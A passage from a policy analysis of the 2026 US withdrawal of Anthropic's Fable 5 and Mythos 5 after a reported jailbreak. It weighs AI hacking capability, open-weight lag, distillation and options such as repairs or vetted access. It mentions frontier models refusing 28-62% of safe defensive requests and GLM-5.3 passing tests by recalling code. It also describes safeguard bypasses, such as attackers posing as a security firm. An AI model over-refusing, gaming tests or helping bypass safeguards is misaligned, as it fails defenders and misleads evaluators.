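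When a developer improves the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, every user gets the improvement at once, whereas thousands of organisations may each have to install the patch for a software flaw. A researcher could therefore publish a jailbreak sooner than an ordinary software flaw. But if the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, publishing it could expose all those that haven't yet been fixed.

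Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse. It would receive jailbreak reports throughout the year, grade them by one standard and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers would keep the details secret for a limited period while the companies worked on fixes, then receive public credit and a payment funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

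CERT/CC has coordinated responses to software flaws in much this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI developers don't have to respond to the reports.

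## Could attackers do the same work with other models?

Attackers could do the work in Amazon's report with other models. Anthropic tested other models after the shutdown and names eight that produced the report's one exploit demonstration. Five are its own, from the small Haiku 4.5 up to Opus 4.8, and the others are OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic says many models could also identify the vulnerabilities, but it names only Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, so finding the flaws may have been harder than demonstrating the exploit.

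The export controls covered none of these models, so someone who wanted the help described in the report could still get it on June 13.

The re-test can't show that other models match Mythos 5 in general. Even Haiku 4.5 passed, so the test is too easy to separate the more capable models. Opus 4.8 also passed, yet it finishes Firefox exploits only a tenth as often as Mythos 5. We need harder tests to find out whether attackers could replace Mythos 5 on harder work.

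### Closed rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models private. OpenAI was close behind Anthropic by the spring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one model family.

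In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.5, more capable and more permissive. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The ordinary GPT-5.5 had earned less than half as many flags as Mythos 5 when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, so the ranking depends on the version and the test. Axios also reports that the security firm Aisle claims its own AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a commercial interest in that claim, but researchers can find many of the same bugs without a Mythos-class model.

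By August, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The most capable ones succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have to get past first.

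### Open-weight models in July

Attackers can run an open-weight model on their own computers without having to get past a company's classifiers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer of such a model can't monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. The developer can still train the model to refuse, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

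AISI tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which is made by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

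Both did worse on longer work. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

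Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The American centre, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

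Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July. CAISI and AISI tested it together and found it better than GLM-5.2, but well behind the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, ran its own code | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

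Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. That sounds poor, but an attacker with a cheap model can keep trying. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

This roughly matches what the best closed models achieve in one attempt. But one success is too little data to establish a success rate, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert someone. Retrying also helps much less with exploits, where Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code.

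### GLM-5.3

AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company had trained the model in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities, and it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

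Like Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, Z.ai's own results show a small gap in triggering flaws and a large one in exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Anthropic's own average for Mythos 5 was 10.75 flags out of 16, or 67%, so these ExploitBench scores must come from a different set-up or way of counting.

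The CyberGym lead means little because scores there are close to the maximum and a crash alone is far from a useful discovery. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the researchers who built CyberGym got 759 crashes from their models, but only 9 were previously unknown flaws.

According to noze, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of ExploitGym's 869 exploit-building tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2, 181 for Fable 5 and 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes a single run with the time limit adjusted for each model's speed, so small differences wouldn't mean much, but the increase from 29 to 105 in two months is large enough to take seriously.

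Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests.

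*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might gain if governments restricted open-weight models, so it has some reason to stress the danger. But it also has a commercial reason not to say that a rival has nearly caught up with one of its best models.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer, multi-stage attack scenarios. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. In those three, it moved through simulated networks, wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed. The result was the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in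 controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

Irregular also found that models' memory of public code can raise their scores on many of these tests. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model recalled the original code and could compare it with the altered version. Such recall helps little with a program the model has never seen. Irregular had seen closed models recall code this way too, so the problem may inflate all the models' scores without changing their ranking much.

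### How many months behind?

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Kind of work | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (weights in late August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Building exploits | 4 to 5 months |

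A fair estimate of the lag in 2026 is therefore four to seven months, with shorter lags on shorter tasks. The last row matters most because Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Less than three months after Fable 5 became the first Mythos-class model released to the public with safeguards, anyone could download a model that built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview.

Mythos 5 is harder to match. If the same lag holds, an open-weight model should match its June performance between October 2026 and January 2027. As of early December, nobody seems to have published an exploit-building test in which one matched it. Closed models have also improved, so an open-weight model that catches up with Mythos 5 will probably still be well behind Mythos 5.2.

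### CyberDualEval

Most of these tests measure ability with safeguards off or easily bypassed. An attacker choosing between models also cares which ones will answer an ordinary request. CyberDualEval, the November 2026 study that measured how much a proof of concept helps in building an exploit, also tested whether models answer such requests.

Saebo and colleagues collected 430 tasks from known vulnerabilities and hacking competitions, and split each into three parts. In the first, the model gets a program's source code and has to find and explain a flaw. In the second, it gets a description of the flaw and has to write a proof of concept. In the third, it has to build an exploit, for example one that runs the attacker's code or retrieves private data. Each part starts afresh, so a model that refuses one can still attempt the next. The models had no internet access.

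The researchers treated explanations and low-grade proofs of concept as safe, and exploits and proofs of concept at grades 3 and 4 as risky. They could check the answers automatically for 401 of the 1,290 parts. They counted an exploit only if it worked on the flawed program and failed on a repaired copy. The following numbers are calculated from their percentages for the 162 risky parts they could check.

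| Models | Response to risky requests | Completed, of 162 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Refused all | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | Refused many | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Refused some | 67 |
| GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Refused almost none | 96 to 103 |

The three models in the last row are open-weight. Of the 1,290 parts, GLM-5.3 refused none, DeepSeek 5 and MiMo 10. They also completed 62% to 68% of the safe work, more than any closed model. The five models that refused every risky request also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

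The zeros in the first row don't measure ability, because nearly all refusals by the closed models came from their companies' filters or a switch to another model. Opus 5.5 was right 78.1% of the time on the safe requests it answered. With a jailbreak, it might well have beaten the open-weight models on the risky requests.

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8's 35 successes are directly relevant to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 completed about a fifth of the risky work without any jailbreak. In eight more cases, its filter stopped the conversation only after the model had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files.

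The study somewhat overstates how useful open-weight models are to attackers. The flaws it uses are all already known, and many come from Exploit-DB, a public collection of exploits, so an attacker could sometimes download what the model produced. The researchers ran each model only once and didn't include any Mythos-class model. The results show which models will help with known flaws, and attackers have little reason to jailbreak Fable 5 for that work.

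Defenders also switch models when one refuses to help. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Saebo and colleagues report that frontier models refused to help Hugging Face's staff with critical defensive work during their response to the attack, so the staff ran open-weight models instead.

### Distillation

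One way for open-weight models to catch up is distillation. Someone sends a strong model a very large number of requests, stores the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. For long tasks, the stored material can include each step the strong model took and how it recovered from mistakes. The strong model's developer can later block the account, but can't retrieve the answers or change the second model.

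Safeguards keep some dangerous answers out of the data a copier collects, but they may be less effective at preventing the underlying skill from being copied. Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so training a copy on harmless programming answers might also make it better at security work, though it is unknown by how much.

The best evidence that people attempt distillation comes from the companies whose models they copy. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) lists illicit distillation among the activities Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) links the cases in Anthropic's report, which also include spying and weapons software, to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

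It is harder to show that distillation made a particular model better at hacking. Dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* repeats an allegation that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.1 from Opus 4.6. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Dualuse disagrees because GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on Dualuse's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank.

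If GLM-5.1 really surpassed Opus 4.6, copying another model's answers (distillation) probably isn't the only reason. A developer can start with distillation and then train its own model on tasks where software checks the results, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Distillation may save months at the start but contribute little to the final improvement.

The security company Graphistry suspects that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but nobody has shown this publicly. GLM-5.2 came out only a week after Fable 5, so Fable 5 can hardly have contributed much to it. GLM-5.3 came out six weeks after Fable 5 returned, so Z.ai would have had time to use Fable 5's answers, but there is no public evidence that it did.

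### What attackers actually use

The most detailed study of real attackers is Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Researchers matched each user's actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the research organisation MITRE. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that this produced 13,873 recorded actions.

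Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malware or otherwise prepare an attack. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. But attackers were starting to use it for later stages. Phishing with AI fell by 8.6% over the year, while looking up user accounts inside compromised systems rose by 8.9%. The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

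All of this happened before Mythos Preview, so models that are now old could already do much of the work that real attackers wanted from AI. Today's open-weight models can probably do most of it.

The 832 accounts aren't a representative sample. Anthropic chose them from the accounts it had banned because it had enough detail about their methods. A careful attacker might never have been caught, and one who ran an open-weight model privately would not appear in Anthropic's records.

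The September misuse report covers the months when stronger models arrived. It describes the most notable cases Anthropic found, all of which involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models except the distillation case. This may mean that Fable 5's safeguards work, or that attackers didn't need Fable 5. It may also be too early to tell, because the model was available for only about two months of the period.

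There is even less evidence about open-weight models. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a serious attack may take longer than a month to prepare and discover.

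In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most criminals aren't held back by any single task, such as finding a new flaw. Their businesses have many steps, and a private AI agent that is fairly good at all of them could help more than a brilliant one that a company monitors. The 832 accounts partly support this, since far more of them used AI for preparation than for the difficult work inside a network. The argument applies less well to an intelligence service searching for an unknown flaw in a well-defended target, a task where Mythos 5's lead would matter most.

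## Does withdrawing one model reduce the risk?

Attackers who lose a model turn to their next best tool, so a withdrawal reduces the risk only to the extent that this tool is worse. It makes no difference to attackers who couldn't get past the model's safeguards anyway. It also takes the model away from defenders, which can increase the risk.

### The calculation

These effects combine roughly as follows:

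benefit = share of attackers who can jailbreak the model × its lead over their next best tool × how long the lead lasts

net effect = benefit − what defenders lose

Suppose that 5% of attackers can jailbreak Fable 5. This figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that a jailbreak gives them everything Mythos 5 can do, and that every attacker's next best tool is Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so the first two terms come to

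5% × (88.4 − 8.8) ≈ 4 percentage points

For reproducing known flaws, where the scores were 83.8% and 78.1%, they come to

5% × (83.8 − 78.1) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

If 1,000 attackers each make one attempt at a Firefox exploit, about 128 succeed while Fable 5 is available and about 88 succeed after its withdrawal. The withdrawal therefore prevents about 40 exploits, nearly a third. If the same attackers instead try to trigger a known flaw, the withdrawal prevents only about 3 of 784 successes.

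The benefit ends when the model comes back or another tool catches up. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. If the 1,000 attackers each tried once a week, its absence would have prevented about 110 Firefox exploits. A six-month withdrawal would have prevented about 1,000 exploits if no other tool had improved, but open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in four to seven months.

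Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption | Benefit, Firefox exploits | Benefit, known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% can jailbreak Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 is next best | 4.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Only 1% can jailbreak it | 0.8 points | 0.06 points |
| The jailbreak costs the model 40% of its ability | 2.2 points | None |
| The next best tool equals Mythos Preview | 0.9 points | 0.04 points |
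| Someone publishes a jailbreak, and 50% can use it | 40 points | 2.9 points |

The 40% loss is the average Zhu and colleagues found on long biology tasks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. If that model would also match Mythos Preview on these two tests, the row with Mythos Preview resembles the situation since then.

Amazon's technique mostly belongs in the right-hand column, because the researchers worked with flaws that were already public or that they had planted. The June withdrawal has a benefit of 4 points only if attackers had, or would soon have had, a different jailbreak that made Fable 5 build exploits reliably. The UK institute's red-teamers had made some progress towards one, but they couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long task.

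### What the calculation leaves out

The attackers most able to jailbreak a model probably include intelligence services and well-funded criminals, who can do far more damage than other attackers. Averaging the benefit of withdrawal over all attackers may therefore understate it. But these groups also have the best alternatives, including their own experts, so the model's advantage over those alternatives may be smaller for them.

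Such groups do use commercial models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-backed group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 companies and government bodies. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points. Cody takes this as evidence that export restrictions can't prevent such attacks. The case is also evidence that a capable attacker may prefer an American model with safeguards to an alternative without them, which is a reason to worry about more powerful American models.

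The tests also count successful attempts rather than harm. One unknown flaw in very widely used software could lead to more harm than many ordinary exploits, but both tests in the calculation start from known flaws.

Anthropic can search most Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and ban an account that looks hostile. It can't monitor an attacker who moves to an open-weight model on his own computer. Withdrawing Fable 5 can therefore make attackers slightly less capable but much harder to detect.

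### The case for withdrawal

The best reason for withdrawing a model is to gain time for repairs. President Trump had issued an executive order on June 2, ten days before the export controls. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 30 days to prioritise the defence of national security, military and civilian government systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It made some sense to block public access to a model that was exceptionally good at building exploits until this work was under way, and one official told Axios that this was the aim.

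The controls lasted 19 days, which was too short to achieve much of it. Many organisations take longer than that to install an existing patch. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, two days before the 30-day deadlines, which were for setting priorities and starting programmes, not for finishing repairs.

Mythos 5 did lead in exploit building, so officials had reason to fear what a jailbreak might expose. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is probably true, but the risk depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that the technique Moussouris described did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous ability, finding several flaws and combining them into an attack without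 human help.

A withdrawal also stops rivals from collecting the model's answers to train their own. Moussouris, who opposed the controls, acknowledges in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the shutdown inconvenienced Chinese developers who distil American models. She says it didn't slow them down, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. Even without those models, a 19-day interruption could hardly have delayed them much longer than that, and they kept any answers they had collected between June 9 and June 12.

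The threat of losing a product also gives developers a strong reason to fix bypasses quickly. David Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Anthropic produced a fix within about two weeks. It also set up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards. We can't tell how much of this it would have done anyway, since it had promised before launch to respond quickly to serious jailbreaks.

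The same pressure could discourage reporting. Amazon told Anthropic about its finding, and within days the government had shut down two models. The next company that finds a minor bypass in a partner's model may hesitate to tell anyone, and developers may become more reluctant to let outsiders look for one.

### The open letter

On June 14, a group of security specialists sent a letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the start-up Corridor, organised the letter. De Boer counted 76 signatories in *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That 'Helps Attackers More Than Defenders'*. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security, the founder of Google's OSS-Fuzz project and the National Security Agency's former chief responsible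 AI officer.

The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but denied that they are "uniquely good" at it. They wrote that the reported jailbreak only let the model review code for security problems, which other American models and the Chinese model Kimi could also do. They expected Chinese open-weight models to be only months behind, and thought China's government probably had private models better than the published ones. They thought it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders under these conditions. They didn't oppose all regulation, but wanted rules that were based on scientific evidence and a democratic process and restricted no more than public safety requires.

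The letter is right about the work Amazon reported but wrong about exploit building, at least on the tests available in June, where Mythos 5 finished Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. As evidence, the signatories noted that AI had been writing working exploits since the previous year. That shows other models could do some of this work, but not that they could do it as often or on equally hard targets.

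Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradict each other, according to SC Media. If the models aren't uniquely good, defenders lose little without them, but if defenders badly need them, attackers would gain from them too. Korman also noted that most defenders never had access to Mythos.

The contradiction mostly disappears once we recognize that a model can be far better at building exploits but only modestly better at finding and repairing flaws, which takes up much of defenders' time. If enough attackers can jailbreak such a model, the government has a better argument than the signatories allowed, because withdrawing it takes a large advantage from each of those attackers and a smaller one from each defender.

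### The Wassenaar precedent

Moussouris compares the June order with the controls on "intrusion software" added in 2013 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. The members hoped to keep surveillance and hacking tools from people who would abuse them. According to Luta Security, the wording was so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities, responding to attacks and other joint defensive work.

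A defender who found a flaw might have needed an export licence before sending details to a colleague abroad, and waiting for one during an attack could have been disastrous. Security researchers and companies objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule for implementing the controls in the United States. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive activity.

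The comparison is good in several respects. In both cases, officials used a broad description to control a dual-use technology, and much of the burden fell on defenders who work across borders. The June letter even covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

The two cases also differ in timing and scope. The American version of the 2013 controls was still a proposal when critics attacked it, so the department could learn of the problem before anyone had to comply. The June letter took effect at once, without public comment. But the letter affected two products, while the intrusion-software controls threatened the exchange of information throughout the security profession. After the letter, researchers could still report flaws to each other and use other models.

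The outcome of the Wassenaar dispute is also a weaker argument against controls than Moussouris suggests, because the members kept the controls and exempted defensive work. Lutnick did something similar on June 26, when he let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The precedent shows that officials should write exemptions for defenders before a control takes effect, but we can learn little from it about how much a control hinders attackers.

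Moussouris and Cody also mention the 1990s, when the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Software makers shipped weaker encryption as a result, and attackers benefited. Cody adds that by 1996 the government had moved most commercial encryption from the weapons rules to Commerce Department controls, because it couldn't contain published mathematics. He argues that an AI model is just as hard to contain, since anyone can send a file across a border in seconds.

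That argument works for open-weight models but not for Fable 5, whose weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The company shut off every user within hours. Withdrawing such a model is easy to enforce, but attackers can use something else, which weakens the effect.

### What defenders lost

For the tasks that Fable 5's classifiers block, defenders lost little in the shutdown, because those requests already went to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. The open letter itself says that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day. CyberScoop reports that some users couldn't use it for basic defensive work.

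They did lose help with work that Fable 5 permits, such as repairing a known flaw, and with ordinary programming. Much of security consists of such work. The loss is hard to quantify, but the model had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it.

Mythos 5 was a larger loss for those who had it, because it helps with security work that Fable 5 blocks. SC Media puts the membership of Project Glasswing at about 200. In the OSS-Fuzz test, which gives a model no hint about where to look, Mythos 5 crashed 80.0% of targets and Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5%. An approved defender who fell back to Opus 4.8 lost the full 18.5-point lead. In the invented example, the average attacker lost only 5% of that, or about 0.9 points.

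Some partners may have lost much less. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and a partner who could return to Mythos Preview would have lost only 3.3 points on the same test.

Withdrawing Mythos 5 also added almost nothing to the calculated benefit, because attackers couldn't sign up for the model. The government could have achieved nearly all of that benefit by restricting only Fable 5, although officials may have had other worries about Mythos 5, such as the choice of foreign partners.

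Cody illustrates what defenders lost by citing the more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities Glasswing had found before the shutdown. Nearly all of them must have come from Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 had been public for three days. The figure also measures the finding of flaws more than their repair, and maintainers were already far behind on Anthropic's earlier findings. With a backlog that long, going two weeks without help writing and checking patches does more harm than going without new findings, which may do little.

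### Attacks and patching during the shutdown

Records of attacks and repairs from those weeks would be better evidence than any of these estimates. Moussouris writes that adversaries never stopped, but gives no figures. Anthropic's detailed account of the episode does not mention any change in attacks or in the rate of patching. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that the suspension "weakens defenses", but this was a prediction.

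Even good records might not show whether the shutdown reduced the risk. It lasted only 19 days, attacks often come to light much later, and investigators rarely know which model an attacker used. If few attackers could jailbreak Fable 5 in its first three days, removing it would have affected too few attacks to show up in national statistics. The effect on patching would be easier to study. Glasswing's partners could compare how many flaws they confirmed and repaired in the weeks before, during and after the shutdown, though they would have to separate the effect of Mythos 5 from that of Mythos Preview.

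### Repairing the safeguards

CNAS lists several responses that officials could match to the severity of a jailbreak. The mildest is to fix the jailbreak itself. A developer could also correct a wider weakness in the safeguards, or limit access to users who verify their identity. The most drastic response on the list is to cut off public access.

The calculation assumes that a repair reduces the share of attackers who can jailbreak the model but leaves its abilities unchanged. Tom's Hardware notes that Fable 5 can still find the flaws with Anthropic's new classifier in place. If a repair cut the share from 5% to 1%, it would reduce the risk on the Firefox test by about 3.2 points, compared with 4 points for a withdrawal, and everyone could keep using the model.

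The June repair was much narrower than that. It blocks one technique, which gave attackers only help they can also get from Opus 4.8, so they lost almost nothing. Defenders now get the weaker model more often, which Moussouris calls "friendly fire". She points out that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Unless the repair also stops more dangerous variants of the technique, it may well have harmed defenders more than attackers.

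Anthropic could also have widened the block while it worked on a more precise one, as it did with biology questions at launch. Temporarily blocking nearly all security requests would have annoyed security professionals, but programmers, writers and scientists could have kept using the model. This wouldn't have satisfied an official who believed that jailbreaks would get past any classifier.

### Trusted access

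Another option is to give the strongest version of a model only to vetted users. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing before the controls, and the government took much the same approach when it let more than 100 American companies and agencies regain access to Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that this mirrored Anthropic's order of release, and that the return of Fable 5 put things back to how they were before the intervention.

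OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before its public release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model in advance. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview began on June 26 with around 20 government-approved companies. The government cleared a broad launch on July 8.

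A limited preview disrupts users less than a withdrawal because nobody has started to rely on the model. It also lets a developer see how the safeguards work with real users. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to learn both whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could complete normal work. But the company objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others who need them.

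Restricting access to 20 companies seriously limits the benefit to defenders. Large companies already have good security teams, and a small hospital has more to gain from a capable model. The June executive order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Giving them access to these models would require checking many more organisations than Glasswing or the GPT-5.6 preview did, and each one would add an account that an attacker could steal.

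### Testing before release

Testing a model before release is less disruptive than withdrawing it later, if the tests find the problem. The executive order of June 2 set up a framework for this. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

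In its own testing, OpenAI used computing time equal to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. People outside the company also searched for them.

Still, no test period can find every jailbreak. The government had reportedly helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, but Amazon found the bypass within days. The UK institute had already found a more serious jailbreak that worked for single questions, but Anthropic launched the model because it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Testing helps most when everyone knows beforehand which results would stop a release.

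Companies don't seem to know what approval requires. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody knew the requirements, apparently including the administration. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but kept it secret, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress. Conner found the framework still unpublished in October, and his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers or who has access to it.

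Conner calls the result licensing in all but name, since a company that declines to cooperate has seen what happened to Anthropic. Developers also can't design safeguards to meet a secret standard, and researchers can't check whether it measures the right thing.

### One rule for all developers

The June controls applied to one company, although others had models that could do the work described in Amazon's report. CyberScoop notes that the Commerce Department left out Daybreak, an OpenAI product that also finds and patches flaws. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model and whether the department had measured every model by the same standard.

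Officials could answer that they did apply one standard and that only Mythos-class models exceeded it. The June scores for exploit building support this. GPT-5.5 scored slightly below Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, so extending the controls to GPT-5.5 would hardly have increased their benefit. Restricting it to prevent people from reproducing known flaws would also have achieved little, because open-weight models could reproduce many of them.

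Within weeks, an attacker who could jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol had a much closer substitute for Fable 5 than Opus 4.8. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol broadly in July and reported that it was about as good as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were equally easy to jailbreak, the benefit of withdrawing Fable 5 alone would have been closer to 0.9 points than 4. A rule that covers every model above a certain level of ability avoids this problem, and it doesn't reward the company whose rival gets into trouble first.

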